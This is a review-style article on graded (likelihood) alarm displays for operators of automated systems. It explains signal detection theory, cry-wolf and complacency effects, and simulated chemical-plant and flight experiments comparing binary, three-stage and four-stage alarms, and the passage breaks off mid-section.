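# Effects of graded alerting displays on operator awareness, complacency and intervention quality

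## What graded alerts are and how their effects are measured

A graded alerting display warns the person supervising an automated system of a possible problem, using three or more levels or a continuous scale. A binary alarm, such as a hallway smoke detector, has a single threshold separating alarm from no alarm. Graded displays include traffic alerts in airliner cockpits, collision warnings in many cars, ranked alarms in control rooms and hospitals, and AI systems that attach a confidence score to each answer, though what they grade varies considerably.

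Designers add levels to alarms because people who have experienced many false alarms from binary systems respond late or stop responding. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, cite analyses that trace a significant number of accidents and incidents in aviation and process control to inappropriate responses to alarms. A graded display gives more information about each alert than a binary one, but the operator may not act better on it, because extra levels take time to read and someone who receives a low-level warning may wait for a higher one. Researchers therefore study how grading affects four outcomes: what operators know about the situation, how fast they respond, how carefully they keep checking the system, and how good their interventions are.

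### Why detectors make errors

Alerting systems work from noisy evidence, such as a temperature reading, a radar track or a probability from a computer model. Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, is the standard account of the errors this noise causes. Suppose that readings in normal states scatter around one average, and readings during critical events scatter around a higher one. On a graph, the two sets form bell curves, and where the curves overlap, the same reading can come from either state. The system issues an alert whenever a reading passes its threshold. As long as the curves overlap, no threshold can eliminate both false alerts and missed events. A low ("liberal") threshold catches most critical events but also flags many normal readings, while a high ("conservative") threshold raises few false alerts but misses more events.

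The distance between the two averages, counted in standard deviations, is the detector's sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"). One can compute it from the hit rate (the share of critical events that trigger an alert) and the false-alarm rate (the share of normal states that do):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A detector that catches 84 percent of critical events and flags 50 percent of normal states has a d′ of about 1, as does one that catches 50 percent and flags 16 percent. These could be the same detector at two thresholds, because moving the threshold trades misses against false alarms without changing d′. Only better sensors or better models raise d′.

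Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the classical rule for setting the alert threshold. It depends on how serious misses and false alarms are and on the base rate, which is the share of all cases in which a critical event is present. The threshold should be higher when events are rare and lower when misses are serious. According to Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, designers usually follow a fail-safe approach that prioritises avoiding misses, so most decision aids err towards false alarms.

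Operators rarely know a system's hit rate, but, as Manzey and colleagues point out, they can learn from experience how often its output is right. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the probability that a critical event is present, given an alert. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the probability that no critical event is present, given no alert. Both depend on the base rate of critical events as well as on the detector. In their simulation, the alarm detected 80 percent of critical events and flagged 40 percent of normal ones. Raising only the base rate increased its PPV from 10 to 90 percent and reduced its NPV from 98 to 41 percent. The same alarm's alerts may therefore deserve much less trust in a plant where faults are rarer.

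### A worked example

In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 readings are critical. A liberal threshold flags 19 of those 20 and 98 of the 980 normal readings, so about five alerts in six are false. Adding a second, stricter threshold divides the alerts into alarms, for readings above it, and warnings, for readings between the two thresholds.

| Display | Output | Readings | Critical | Share critical |
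|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Alarm | 117 | 19 | 16% |
| Binary | No alarm | 883 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Graded | Alarm | 24 | 14 | 58% |
| Graded | Warning | 93 | 5 | 5% |
| Graded | No alert | 883 | 1 | 0.1% |

Both displays use the same detector. Its d′ is 2.9 at the first threshold and 2.8 at the second, and the small difference comes from rounding to whole readings. The operator still learns more from the graded display, because each alert indicates either a 58 percent or a 5 percent chance of trouble, whereas every binary alert indicates a 16 percent chance. A binary alarm at the stricter threshold would also reach 58 percent, but it would miss six of the 20 events instead of one.

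Whether the extra information should change what the operator does is a matter of costs. Consider an alert that the operator has no means of checking. Call the cost of a needless action C_false and the cost of a miss C_miss. Acting on the alert costs (1 − PPV) × C_false on average, and ignoring it costs PPV × C_miss. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice if

PPV > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

*Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (Motro, Ghosh and Bhat, 2017) derives the same rule for deciding when a car should issue a collision alarm, and suggests as an illustration that an unnoticed collision might be 10 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio puts the cutoff at a probability of 1/11, or 9 percent. An operator with the binary alarm should then act on all 117 alarms, which results in 98 needless actions and one miss. If a needless action counts as one unit of harm and a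 miss as 10, the total is 108 units. An operator with the graded display should act on the alarms but not the warnings, which results in 10 needless actions and six misses, or 70 units, about a third less.

The benefit of the second alert level depends, though, on how bad a miss is compared with a needless action. If a miss is more than 17.6 times as bad, the operator should act on warnings as well as alarms, and the two displays lead to identical behaviour. If a miss is less than 0.7 times as bad, the operator should not act even on alarms, so the second level again changes no decision.

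Many operators can also cross-check an alert by looking at the underlying data before they act. If a check takes almost no time or effort and shows conclusively whether the alert is correct, they should check every alert, whatever its level. Alert levels become useful again when checking takes time away from other work.

### Four things a display can grade

The two levels in the example differ in the probability that a critical event is present, which makes the display a likelihood alarm. A display can also grade urgency (the time left for a useful response), severity (how bad the outcome would be) or the system's confidence in its own estimate. These quantities are easy to confuse, and one can be high while another is low.

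The urgency of a possible collision is different from its likelihood. A car that cuts across two seconds ahead may be almost certain to clear the lane in time, while a driver who is looking elsewhere will probably hit a lorry stalled fifteen seconds ahead, but there is still time to avoid it. Motro and colleagues define the two separately. Their basic alarm concerns the probability that two vehicles will collide before a cutoff time, and a designer can combine several such alarms with different cutoffs to measure time to collision.

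In an experiment that bears on severity, Wiczorek and Meyer gave 72 students a visual search task with an aid that suggested whether a target was present. They told some students that they were screening for cancer and others that they were sorting two types of tissue. The aids had the same predictive values under both descriptions, so a likelihood display would have looked the same. Students could look at an image again for a small point penalty. Those who believed they were looking for cancer did this more often, even though the points at stake were the same. Most of the increase came from students whose aid was prone to false alarms. People evidently respond to severity even when the display does not grade it, which makes it harder to study likelihood alone.

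Confidence is the hardest of the four to define. Suppose a collision system simulates possible futures and finds a crash in 30 percent of them. If it simulated only 10 futures, that figure is close to a guess. If it simulated 10,000, a standard bound that Motro and colleagues use puts the chance of an error larger than five percentage points below one in 100,000. The estimated likelihood is 30 percent in both cases, but the system has good grounds for it only in the second. The bound covers only sampling error, and more samples would not correct a wrong model of how cars move. Products often label a single score "confidence" when it is an estimate of likelihood, so readers of the experimental literature need to check what a display computed as well as what its designers called it.

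### The operator as a second detector

Most operators have evidence besides the alert, such as a gauge, a view through the windscreen or a patient's face. Meyer and Kuchar treat the aid and the human as two detectors in a row, with the human deciding last. The human does best by lowering their own threshold after an alert and raising it when there is none. In one of their examples, human and aid both have a d′ of 1, and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. The human's threshold, measured on the scale of the evidence, should start at −0.69, drop to −1.32 after an alert and rise to 0.31 without one.

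Their results show how much joint sensitivity is lost when an aid gives only a binary signal. An operator with a d′ of 1 who makes perfect use of an equally sensitive binary aid can reach a joint d′ of about 1.3, compared with a maximum of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41, if the aid passed on its full, continuous evidence. With an aid twice as sensitive as the operator, the figures are 2.06 and 2.24. A graded display should fall between the binary and continuous figures, so on this model grading can add at most a fairly modest amount to joint sensitivity. The model also assumes that the human and the aid draw on independent information, but they often rely on the same instruments.

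It also assumes that people use the aid perfectly, and they do not. Many experiments have found that people shift their thresholds too little when probabilities or payoffs change, which psychologists call "sluggish beta". Meyer and Kuchar calculate that an operator who overtrusts a weak aid can do worse than they would have done alone, while one who undertrusts a strong aid can do worse than the aid would have done alone. The operator and aid together outperform either one alone only within a narrow range of trust. If grading has a larger benefit, it probably comes from showing the operator how much weight each alert deserves.

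*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the same theory to AI oversight. It describes monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task and separates the availability of cues (logs, uncertainty estimates, alerts) from the overseer's ability to notice them and tell them apart. A graded display adds cues, but only an experiment can show whether people notice them.

### Compliance, reliance and the cry-wolf effect

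People can depend on an alerting system in two ways. Compliance means taking the action an alert calls for, and reliance means not acting or checking while there is no alert. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) makes this distinction, and Meyer (2004) developed it into a general analysis in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. In principle, compliance should depend on the PPV, which is how often alarms are right, and reliance should depend on the NPV, which is how often there is no hazard when there is no alarm.

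Experimenters measure compliance by the share of alerts on which people act, or by how fast they respond to a true alert. Reliance is harder to observe because it consists of not acting. One method is to give people a second task and measure how well they do it while the alerting system is silent, since an operator who keeps checking the gauges has less attention for it. Another is to track their eyes, as Wickens, Dixon and colleagues did in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005) with people flying simulated drones. A third is to use signal detection theory to compute how far people shift their thresholds after an alert and in its absence. In Meyer and Kuchar's example, the warranted shifts are 0.63 for compliance and 1.01 for reliance.

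If compliance and reliance were independent, false alarms would damage only compliance and misses only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* with 32 students, who used a joystick to track a drifting target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. One group had no alarm for gauge failures, and a second had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms over 80 trials. The fourth group's alarm missed 32 of the 40 failures but never sounded falsely. The students knew in advance which way their alarm tended to err.

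Misses had roughly the effects the theory predicts. Students with the miss-prone alarm kept checking the gauge while the alarm was silent, and the few times it sounded, they responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect alarm (0.41 seconds). False alarms hurt performance both when the alarm sounded and when it was silent. Students with the alarm prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, and their tracking suffered even during silence, although this alarm never missed a failure. They tracked worse than students who had no alarm.

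The groups had eight students each and the alarms were rather extreme, so the result needs support from other studies. Wiczorek and Meyer list several later experiments with the same asymmetry, and they found a version of it in their own data. With the cancer description, students whose aid was prone to false alarms re-checked its "target" and "no target" results alike, whereas those whose aid was prone to misses mainly re-checked "no target". The asymmetry disappeared with the tissue description.

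One of the two main explanations is that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and may lower people's opinion of the whole system. The other is that reliance may be fragile because people dread overlooking something. Wiczorek and Meyer lean towards the second, since the students in their experiment re-checked "no target" verdicts more often than "target" verdicts even when the two were equally reliable, but they say they cannot settle the question from this experiment.

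The asymmetry matters for graded displays. In the worked example, splitting the alarm left 98 false alerts in place but relabelled 88 of them as warnings. The relabelling could protect trust in the alarms if people forgive false warnings because a warning is a weaker claim than an alarm, but not if false warnings annoy them as much as false alarms do.

The cry-wolf effect is a slower or less frequent response to alerts after many false ones. Manzey and colleagues produced it in the first of four experiments, in which 56 students had five seconds to respond to each output of a quality alarm and could not check it. In the second half of the session, students whose alarm had a PPV of 10 percent acted on about 16 percent of alarms, while those whose alarm had a PPV of 70 or 90 percent acted on nearly all of them. Of the 35 students whose alarm had a PPV of 50 percent or less, 16 ignored more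 than nine alarms in ten.

A correct response earned two points and either kind of error lost two. With equal penalties, the cutoff in the decision rule is 50 percent, so students were right to ignore alarms with a PPV of 10 or 30 percent, which also gave them more time for their other task. Students in these two groups who answered some or all of the alarms earned fewer points than they could have, because they couldn't tell which alarms were true. At a PPV of 50 percent, answering an alarm and ignoring it earned the same number of points on average. In the second experiment, participants could cross-check the alarms, and the cry-wolf effect was dramatically smaller. An experimenter therefore needs to know the penalties for errors and what else the operator could have done before treating a low response rate as evidence of a problem.

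### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency is relying too much on an automated system, by checking it less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Calling an operator complacent therefore requires knowing how much checking would have been right. An operator who doesn't check a warning with a 5 percent chance of being true may be careless or may be using time sensibly, depending on how much effort the check takes and how much harm a miss would cause.

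*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. An experiment in which participants only watch one display may therefore show little complacency, whatever the display looks like. The review also covers automation bias, the tendency to give an automated recommendation more weight than it deserves. Researchers had usually studied the two separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a single attention-based model to explain both.

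Researchers can distinguish automation bias from complacency by the errors that reveal them. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link incorrect advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. For example, an operator shows automation bias by shutting down a pump on a false alarm despite a normal pressure reading in plain view, and complacency by overlooking a falling pressure because no alert has sounded. A "58 percent" label on an alarm might weaken automation bias by reminding people that alarms can be wrong, while a finely graded scale might increase complacency by persuading them that the system will detect every problem.

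### Awareness, speed and quality

Most researchers use the engineer Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. In the standard measure, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, researchers pause a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator questions. They might ask what the pressure in the second tank was (perception), whether the pump or the sensor is at fault (understanding), and how long it will be until the tank overflows (anticipation). The score is the share of correct answers. It is best to report it separately for each level, because an operator may remember that a light was amber without knowing why.

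Response latency is the time to the operator's first relevant action, which experimenters usually take from a log of key presses or control movements. The result can depend on whether they count from the alert or from the event. For example, a graded display might give a warning ten seconds before a binary alarm would sound, and the operator might act six seconds after the warning. This operator is slower than a colleague who answers the binary alarm in two seconds if latency is counted from the alert, but six seconds faster if it is counted from the event.

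Intervention quality covers whether the operator intervenes when needed, takes the right action in time, and corrects it if it fails. A common measure is the share of correct joint decisions by human and alarm system, which Manzey and colleagues define as acting on true alarms, ignoring false ones, and stepping in when the system misses something. This measure has a weakness when base rates are low. If only 10 percent of alarms are true (a PPV of 10 percent), an operator who ignored every alarm would be right about 90 percent of them but would miss every critical event the system had caught. Researchers should therefore weight missed events and responses to false alarms by how serious their consequences are, or at least report them separately.

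Faster responses can be worse ones, as the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues illustrates. The false-alarm-prone system gave 72 alarms, 32 of them false, so a student who hit the key the instant each alarm sounded would have had an excellent latency but been wrong 44 percent of the time. The students who used this system took over a second longer than those with the perfect alarm, apparently because they read the gauge before answering, and they went along with only 35 percent of the false alarms. They still told failures from normal states less well than students without any alarm (a d′ of 2.04 against 3.03). A display that merely hurried them would have improved their latency but led them to accept more false alarms.

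## Splitting one alarm into warnings and alarms in a simulated chemical plant

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm in *Likelihood alarm displays* (1988). Participants did a manual tracking task while monitoring a display of four numbers and deciding whether they came from a normal or a critical state. A simulated monitoring system analysed the same data and signalled how likely a critical state was, at one of four levels, using colours in one version of the display and synthetic speech in another. The researchers hoped that operators would act at once on the strongest alerts and investigate only the uncertain ones, leaving more attention for tracking.

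Later researchers describe the results differently. Clark and Bustamante (2008), in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, report that likelihood alerts improved performance on both tasks. Wickens and Colcombe, whose own student pilots gained nothing from a third alert level, report in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that the alerts had no effect on tracking and improved monitoring only when the tracking was difficult. The earlier experiment had four participants, too few to settle the matter.

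### Likelihood alarms during simulated flight

*Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005) tested the idea on 30 students, who each used both a binary and a graded alarm system. The students did a tracking task and managed a set of pumps on one screen. Alarms for engine trouble appeared on a second screen, at a right angle to the first, and the students could either ignore an alarm or press a key to see the engines' oil temperature and pressure. Each 30-minute session had 100 alarms, of which 18 were true. The binary alarms all looked and sounded the same. The graded system split them into 84 low-likelihood alarms, of which 4 were true, and 16 high-likelihood alarms, of which 14 were true. The experimenters told the students how reliable each type was.

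With the binary alarm, students looked up the engine data after 56 percent of true alarms and 54 percent of false ones, as expected if they could not tell the two apart. With the graded alarm, they did so after 80 percent of true alarms and 27 percent of false ones. Per session, this means they investigated about 14 of the 18 real problems instead of 10, and looked up data after 22 false alarms instead of 44. The graded alarm increased look-ups after true alarms more when workload was high.

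The students had good reason to ignore the low-likelihood alarms. Counting the points from both steps of the task, looking at the engine data earned more than ignoring an alarm if the alarm had more than a one-in-seven chance of being true, assuming students read the data correctly. The binary alarm had an 18 percent chance of being true, just above that cutoff, while the low-likelihood alarm had a 5 percent chance, well below it.

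The two types of alarm also differed in how urgent they seemed. The low-likelihood alarm was a yellow circle with the word "WARNING" and a low tone, while the high-likelihood alarm was a red circle with the word "DANGER" and a much higher tone. Bustamante and Bliss cite earlier research suggesting that an alarm's reliability outweighs its apparent urgency, but their experiment cannot separate the effects of reliability and urgency.

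In a master's thesis, *Using Signal Detection Theory to Examine the Effects of Workload*, Bustamante (2005) gave 30 students the same kinds of task and found that they had higher sensitivity with the graded alarm and did the engine task better. Clark and Bustamante then varied the probability of a malfunction in simulated flights with 40 students. Grading made the students more accurate in choosing which alarms to acknowledge, especially when that probability was 10 percent rather than 90 percent, but it did not change their general readiness to respond. The smaller benefit at 90 percent makes sense, because when nearly every alarm is true, there are few false alarms for the levels to help identify.

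### The plant and its payoffs

*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared binary alarms with graded, three-stage alarms in a simulated chemical plant. The study randomly assigned 60 participants to four groups, which differed in alarm type and in whether participants could cross-check the alarm.

Participants had two tasks on one screen. In the ordering task, they had 15 seconds to calculate how much of a chemical the plant needed, by subtracting one number from another, and submit the answer. In the alert task, a container of finished product appeared every eight seconds, and an automatic system classified its molecular weight. A green light meant the weight was acceptable, and a red light meant it was too high. The graded system also had an amber light, with the message that the weight was "possibly too high". Participants could click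 "repair" or do nothing. Those in the cross-check groups could also click "check" to open a picture of the container, in which 15 green marks meant it was intact and 16 meant it was faulty.

A correct order earned 1.5 points. Repairing an intact container or leaving a faulty one unrepaired lost 2 points. Participants first practised on 60 containers, with a sound after every wrong decision, so they could learn how much to trust each light. They then did both tasks together for 100 containers, or about 15 minutes, without feedback.

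Both systems used the same detector (d′ = 1.7) and the same liberal first threshold, so they gave the same 68 alerts. The graded system's second threshold classified 52 of them as warnings. The counts below follow from the 30 percent base rate and the predictive values that Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk give for this experiment in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*.

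| Display | Output | Containers | Faulty | Intact | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Alarm | 68 | 29 | 39 | 43% |
| Binary | No alarm | 32 | 1 | 31 | 3% |
| Graded | Alarm | 16 | 14 | 2 | 88% |
| Graded | Warning | 52 | 15 | 37 | 29% |
| Graded | No alert | 32 | 1 | 31 | 3% |

Of the 30 faulty containers, 15 came with a warning and 14 with an alarm. In Bustamante and Bliss's engine task, only 4 of the 18 real problems were at the lower level. The difference comes mainly from detector quality, since the detector in the engine task had a d′ of almost 4. A weak detector gives intermediate readings to many real faults, and a second threshold classes those faults as warnings.

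### The cry-wolf effect moves to the warnings

Without the option to check, participants with the binary system repaired after about 67 percent of alarms. Those with the graded system repaired after 99 percent of alarms and 31 percent of warnings, so they acted on fewer alerts overall (47 percent). Grading therefore moved the cry-wolf effect from the alarms to the warnings, where ignoring an alert is more often the right decision.

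Wiczorek and Manzey found significantly fewer wrong decisions with the graded system. They say that both kinds of error fell, but their response rates suggest that only needless repairs did. Participants in these groups had no information besides the light, so they could not tell true alerts from false ones within a level. A binary group that acts on 67 percent of its alarms should therefore make about 26 needless repairs per 100 containers and leave about 11 faults unrepaired, including the one that the detector misses. By the same calculation, the graded group should make about 13 needless repairs and also leave about 11 faults unrepaired, nearly all of them marked by an amber light.

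The follow-up by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk supports this reading. They gave 44 students the same plant without cross-checks, and this time told them the true predictive values after practice. One group had a binary alarm, one a three-stage system and one a four-stage system. The binary group acted on 38 of 68 alarms, and the three-stage group acted on all 16 alarms and 12 of the 52 warnings. The three-stage group made significantly fewer needless repairs, but the groups did not differ significantly in missed faults.

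How much it matters that so many warnings went unanswered depends on the penalty for missing a fault. In the experiment, this was the same as the penalty for a needless repair, which again puts the cutoff for acting at 50 percent. Ignoring all 52 warnings would have lost 30 points for the 15 faults among them, while acting on all of them would have lost 74 points for the 37 needless repairs. By the same rule, participants should have ignored every binary alarm, because only 43 percent of them were true. Wiczorek and Manzey call the binary group's compliance insufficient, but it was too high under the payoffs they had set.

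Most plants would treat a missed fault as worse than a needless repair. If it is more than about 2.5 times as bad, an operator who cannot check should act on every warning. If it is 10 times as bad, the ratio Motro and colleagues used for car collisions, the responses in this experiment would have caused about 132 units of harm with the binary alarm and 128 with the graded one, while repairing every container with an alert would have caused 49. People would presumably have acted on more alerts if misses had been penalized more heavily, but nobody has shown that they would act on enough amber ones. In a plant like this one, an operator who came to treat amber as green would miss more than half of all faults.

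### Unchecked alarms

When participants could check the containers, both groups made few wrong decisions, and about the same number. The binary group checked 92 percent of its alarms and repaired only 1 percent without checking. The graded group treated warnings exactly as the binary group treated alarms, but it checked only 37 percent of its own alarms and acted on the other 63 percent without checking.

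Fourteen of the 16 alarms were true and the participants had other work to do, so acting on an alarm without looking at the evidence was not necessarily complacency or automation bias. At these rates, they would have repaired about 10 containers unchecked, about 1.3 of them wrongly, and lost 2.5 points, which two correct orders would more than make up for.

A check is worthwhile only if it saves more points than the participant could earn from orders in the same time. An unchecked repair after an alarm is wrong one time in eight, so a check saves 0.25 points on average, or a sixth of the value of an order. If an order takes 10 seconds, the check must take less than 1.7 seconds, which is hardly enough time to open the picture, tell 15 marks from 16 and click again. The best unchecked response to a warning is to ignore it, which is wrong 29 percent of the time, so a check saves 0.58 points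 and is worth up to 3.8 seconds. For a binary alarm the limit is 5.7 seconds.

By this calculation, it made sense to leave most alarms unchecked, and the graded group may even have checked too much. It checked warnings as often as the binary group checked alarms, although checking a warning was worth about a third less.

If "repair" meant shutting down a reactor, and a needless shutdown lost 40 points instead of 2, checking an alarm would save 5 points on average, more than the value of three orders. An operator who skipped 63 percent of such checks would then be complacent. The experiment did not test whether people would adjust to those stakes. Because all its alarms were equally reliable, it is also unclear whether participants skipped checks because they had learned that red alarms were usually correct or simply because the alarms were red.

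The checks in this plant were quick and left no uncertainty, which is rare in industry. Wiczorek and Manzey contrast them with an experiment Bustamante published in 2008, in which the additional data still left at least 12 percent uncertainty. In that experiment, access to the data helped people with a binary alarm but not those with a graded one. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people had already learned enough from the graded alarm that the extra effort seemed pointless.

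In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey made checks more burdensome and found no benefit of graded alarms over binary ones. Varying the proportions of the alert types also made no difference to performance. These results are hard to reconcile with the argument that alert levels help people ration their checks. When checks are burdensome, people with a graded display should still know which ones to skip, and if they stop checking altogether, they should be back in the situation where grading reduced errors. Either people do not ration their checks as neatly as assumed in the calculation, or the advantage is too small to detect reliably in groups of this size.

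### Attention for the second task

Participants with the graded system completed more correct orders than those with the binary one, whether or not they could check. Wiczorek and Manzey attribute this to the time and attention the graded group saved on alerts. Estimated from the response rates, the graded group clicked "repair" about 32 times per 100 containers without checks, compared with 46 times in the binary group. With checks, the graded group opened about 54 pictures per 100 containers and the binary group about 63.

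Fourteen clicks in a quarter of an hour take little time, so the decisions behind them may have mattered more than the clicking itself. Deciding how to respond to an alarm is hard when it is right 43 percent of the time and takes little thought when it is right 88 percent of the time. This explanation is a guess, since the experiment did not measure where participants looked or how long they hesitated.

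The gain did not appear in the follow-up, where the three groups did equally well at ordering. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that students with the binary alarm answered only about 55 percent of alarms this time, so there was less time for grading to save. If this explains the result, grading frees attention mainly for operators who still take a poor alarm seriously, because those who have learned to ignore it have already freed their attention, though they miss more faults.

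The paper's claim that checking reduced ordering performance with the binary alarm but not with the graded one has weaker support. Participants who could check completed fewer orders overall, but the statistical test did not show that this reduction differed between the two alarm types.

### Trust

Participants rated their trust in the system from 0 to 100 after practice and again at the end. They trusted the graded system more, although both systems used the same detector. Wiczorek and Manzey attribute this to people forgiving false warnings more readily than false alarms. Relabelling some alarms as warnings therefore seems to protect trust, at least over 15 minutes.

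However, among participants who could check alerts, trust in the binary system rose slightly during the session and trust in the graded system fell, probably because participants judged each system by the alerts they checked. The graded group mostly checked warnings, and the response rates imply that only about 35 percent of the alerts it checked were true, compared with 43 percent for the binary group. Operators who mainly check warnings, as a graded display encourages, will find a higher proportion of false alerts than operators who check everything. Over months of work, that could lower their opinion of a system whose alarms are mostly right.

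### Rarer faults and longer shifts

Wiczorek and Manzey chose a base rate of 30 percent to keep the sessions short, and acknowledge that critical events are much rarer in safety-related work. If only 1 percent of containers were faulty and the detector stayed the same, only about 14 percent of alarms and 1 percent of warnings would be true. With so many false alarms, the cry-wolf effect could return at the top level and undo the main result. A better detector can prevent this. In Bustamante and Bliss's experiment, 88 percent of the high-likelihood alarms were true even though the probability of a problem was also 1 percent. If events are rare and the detector is mediocre, people may ignore both warnings and alarms.

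The simulated plant classified each container only once, so a warning could never become an alarm, and participants gained nothing by waiting to see whether it would. Many industrial systems instead track a pressure or temperature as it rises, and give a warning first and an alarm later. The results therefore do not show whether operators act early on a warning or learn to wait for the alarm.

Wiczorek and Manzey also did not measure situation awareness. Participants had little to be aware of, since they judged one container at a time and had no process to follow from one to the next. A participant could have scored well by reacting to the colour of the light, without knowing why the molecular weight was too high or whether the fault was likely to recur.

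## More alert stages compared with a stricter two-state alarm

Adding a second threshold to the plant's alarm gave participants more information about each alert and also limited the red light to cases where the evidence was strong. A binary alarm with a higher threshold limits the red light in the same way. If people do equally well with the binary alarm, the benefit attributed to grading comes from the higher threshold, and designers can get it from a simpler display.

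Wiczorek and colleagues suggested that students in their 2014 experiment may have used the four-stage system as a two-stage one, treating yellow as green and amber as red. The system divided the 52 warnings of the three-stage system into 18 amber warnings, half of them true, and 34 yellow ones, of which 18 percent were true. Students acted on all 16 alarms, 12 of the amber warnings and only one of the yellow ones. This may be the only reason they made fewer wrong decisions than the three-stage group.

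### One detector, four displays

In *Do we really need more stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested this explanation by giving one group a binary alarm with its threshold on that line. They randomly assigned 60 students to four displays in the same simulated plant, with the same points for orders and errors. A new container arrived every six seconds. As in the 2014 experiment, students learned after practice how often each of the system's outputs was right and could not cross-check alerts.

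The detector (d′ = 1.7) and the base rate (30 percent) were also the same as before. The percentages below come from the study, but the counts are approximate because they are based on the assumption that the alerts divided as they did in 2014.

| Display | Output | Containers | Faulty | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal binary | Alarm | 68 | 29 | 43% |
| Conservative binary | Alarm | 34 | 23 | 69% |
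| Three stages | Alarm | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| Three stages | Warning | 52 | 15 | 29% |
| Four stages | Alarm | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| Four stages | Amber warning | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| Four stages | Yellow warning | 34 | 6 | 18% |

The conservative alarm gave no signal for about seven of the 30 faulty containers, whereas the other displays gave no signal for only one. Even so, the students who used the conservative alarm left the fewest faults unrepaired. Zirk and colleagues ranked all 59 students with complete data by how many faults they left unrepaired, with lower ranks for fewer faults. The mean rank was 14 with the conservative alarm, 31.6 with four stages, 34.7 with the liberal alarm and 39.9 with three stages. The conservative group differed significantly from each of the others.

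The group with the stricter two-state alarm also had the highest joint sensitivity, the d′ of human and alarm together. Its mean rank of 51.6 was almost the maximum for a group of 15 among 59 people, so hardly anyone in the other groups did as well. The four-stage group (mean rank 31.8) did significantly better than the liberal group (13.7). The three-stage group (23) fell between them and did not differ significantly from either. Differences in needless repairs narrowly missed significance, and all groups did about equally well at ordering chemicals.

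A third stage may still be useful despite the weak result for three stages. Zirk and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect only large effects, and the 2014 experiment found fewer wrong decisions with three stages than with a liberal alarm. The success of the conservative alarm is harder to attribute to chance.

### Probability matching and all-or-nothing responses

People who cannot verify an alarm tend to respond in one of two ways. In probability matching, they act on roughly the share of alarms they believe to be true. In extreme responding, they act on nearly every alarm or almost none. Zirk and colleagues counted a response rate of at least 90 percent or at most 10 percent as extreme and everything in between as matching. This definition of matching is loose, since a student who acted on 80 percent of the liberal alarms would count as matching although only 43 percent of them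 were true.

Matching lowers accuracy, even though it feels sensible. If 69 percent of alarms are true, an operator who acts on all of them is right 69 percent of the time. An operator who acts on a random 69 percent of them is right only 57 percent of the time, because the skipped alarms are as likely to be true as the answered ones. With the liberal alarm, matching is right 51 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

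Most students with the liberal alarm fell into the matching category, as did most with the three-stage system when they received a warning. Students with either graded system acted on nearly all red alarms. In the four-stage group, at least half also acted on nearly all amber warnings, and 10 of 14 ignored nearly all yellow ones. Most of the group therefore responded as if the display had fewer stages, much as Wiczorek and colleagues had suspected.

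With the conservative alarm, all the students made the same number of misses and the same number of needless repairs, so they evidently repaired a container whenever the alarm sounded and never otherwise. The combined sensitivity of student and alarm was therefore the same as that of the alarm alone. On this evidence, the plant could have connected the alarm directly to the repair mechanism and done without the operator.

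The table below uses the counts to estimate how much the guessing worsened results. The first three rows assume that people respond to moderately reliable alerts at a rate that matches the alerts' reliability, and that in the graded systems they act on all red alarms and ignore yellow warnings. The last column counts each miss as ten needless repairs. Figures are rounded and given per 100 containers.

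| Display and response | Misses | Needless repairs | Total errors | Harm if a miss is 10 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal binary, matching | 17.5 | 16.8 | 34 | 192 |
| Three stages, matching on warnings | 11.7 | 12.7 | 24 | 129 |
| Four stages, matching on amber | 11.5 | 6.5 | 18 | 122 |
| Conservative binary, always following | 7 | 11 | 18 | 81 |
| Any display except the conservative one, acting on every alert | 1 | 39 | 40 | 49 |

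With equal penalties, responding to an alert was worthwhile only if it was more likely true than false. The best strategy with the three-stage system, acting on alarms and ignoring warnings, results in 18 errors. So does the best strategy with the four-stage system, whatever the operator does about amber, and so does following the conservative alarm. Under these payoffs, the additional levels gave a perfect decision-maker no advantage over a well-placed single threshold. The conservative alarm did better in practice because people found it easy to use well.

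The same reasoning suggests that a fourth stage helped by leaving fewer alerts on which guessing was a mistake. People guessed when warnings were true 29 percent of the time. Once the system split off the yellow warnings, which were true only 18 percent of the time, most people ignored them, which was correct under the payoffs. Half of the amber warnings were true, so guessing about those did no harm on average.

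### When a miss costs more

The liberal alarm was badly suited to equal penalties, under which students did best to ignore it. Signal detection theory gives the threshold that minimises the average cost for someone who always follows a binary alarm:

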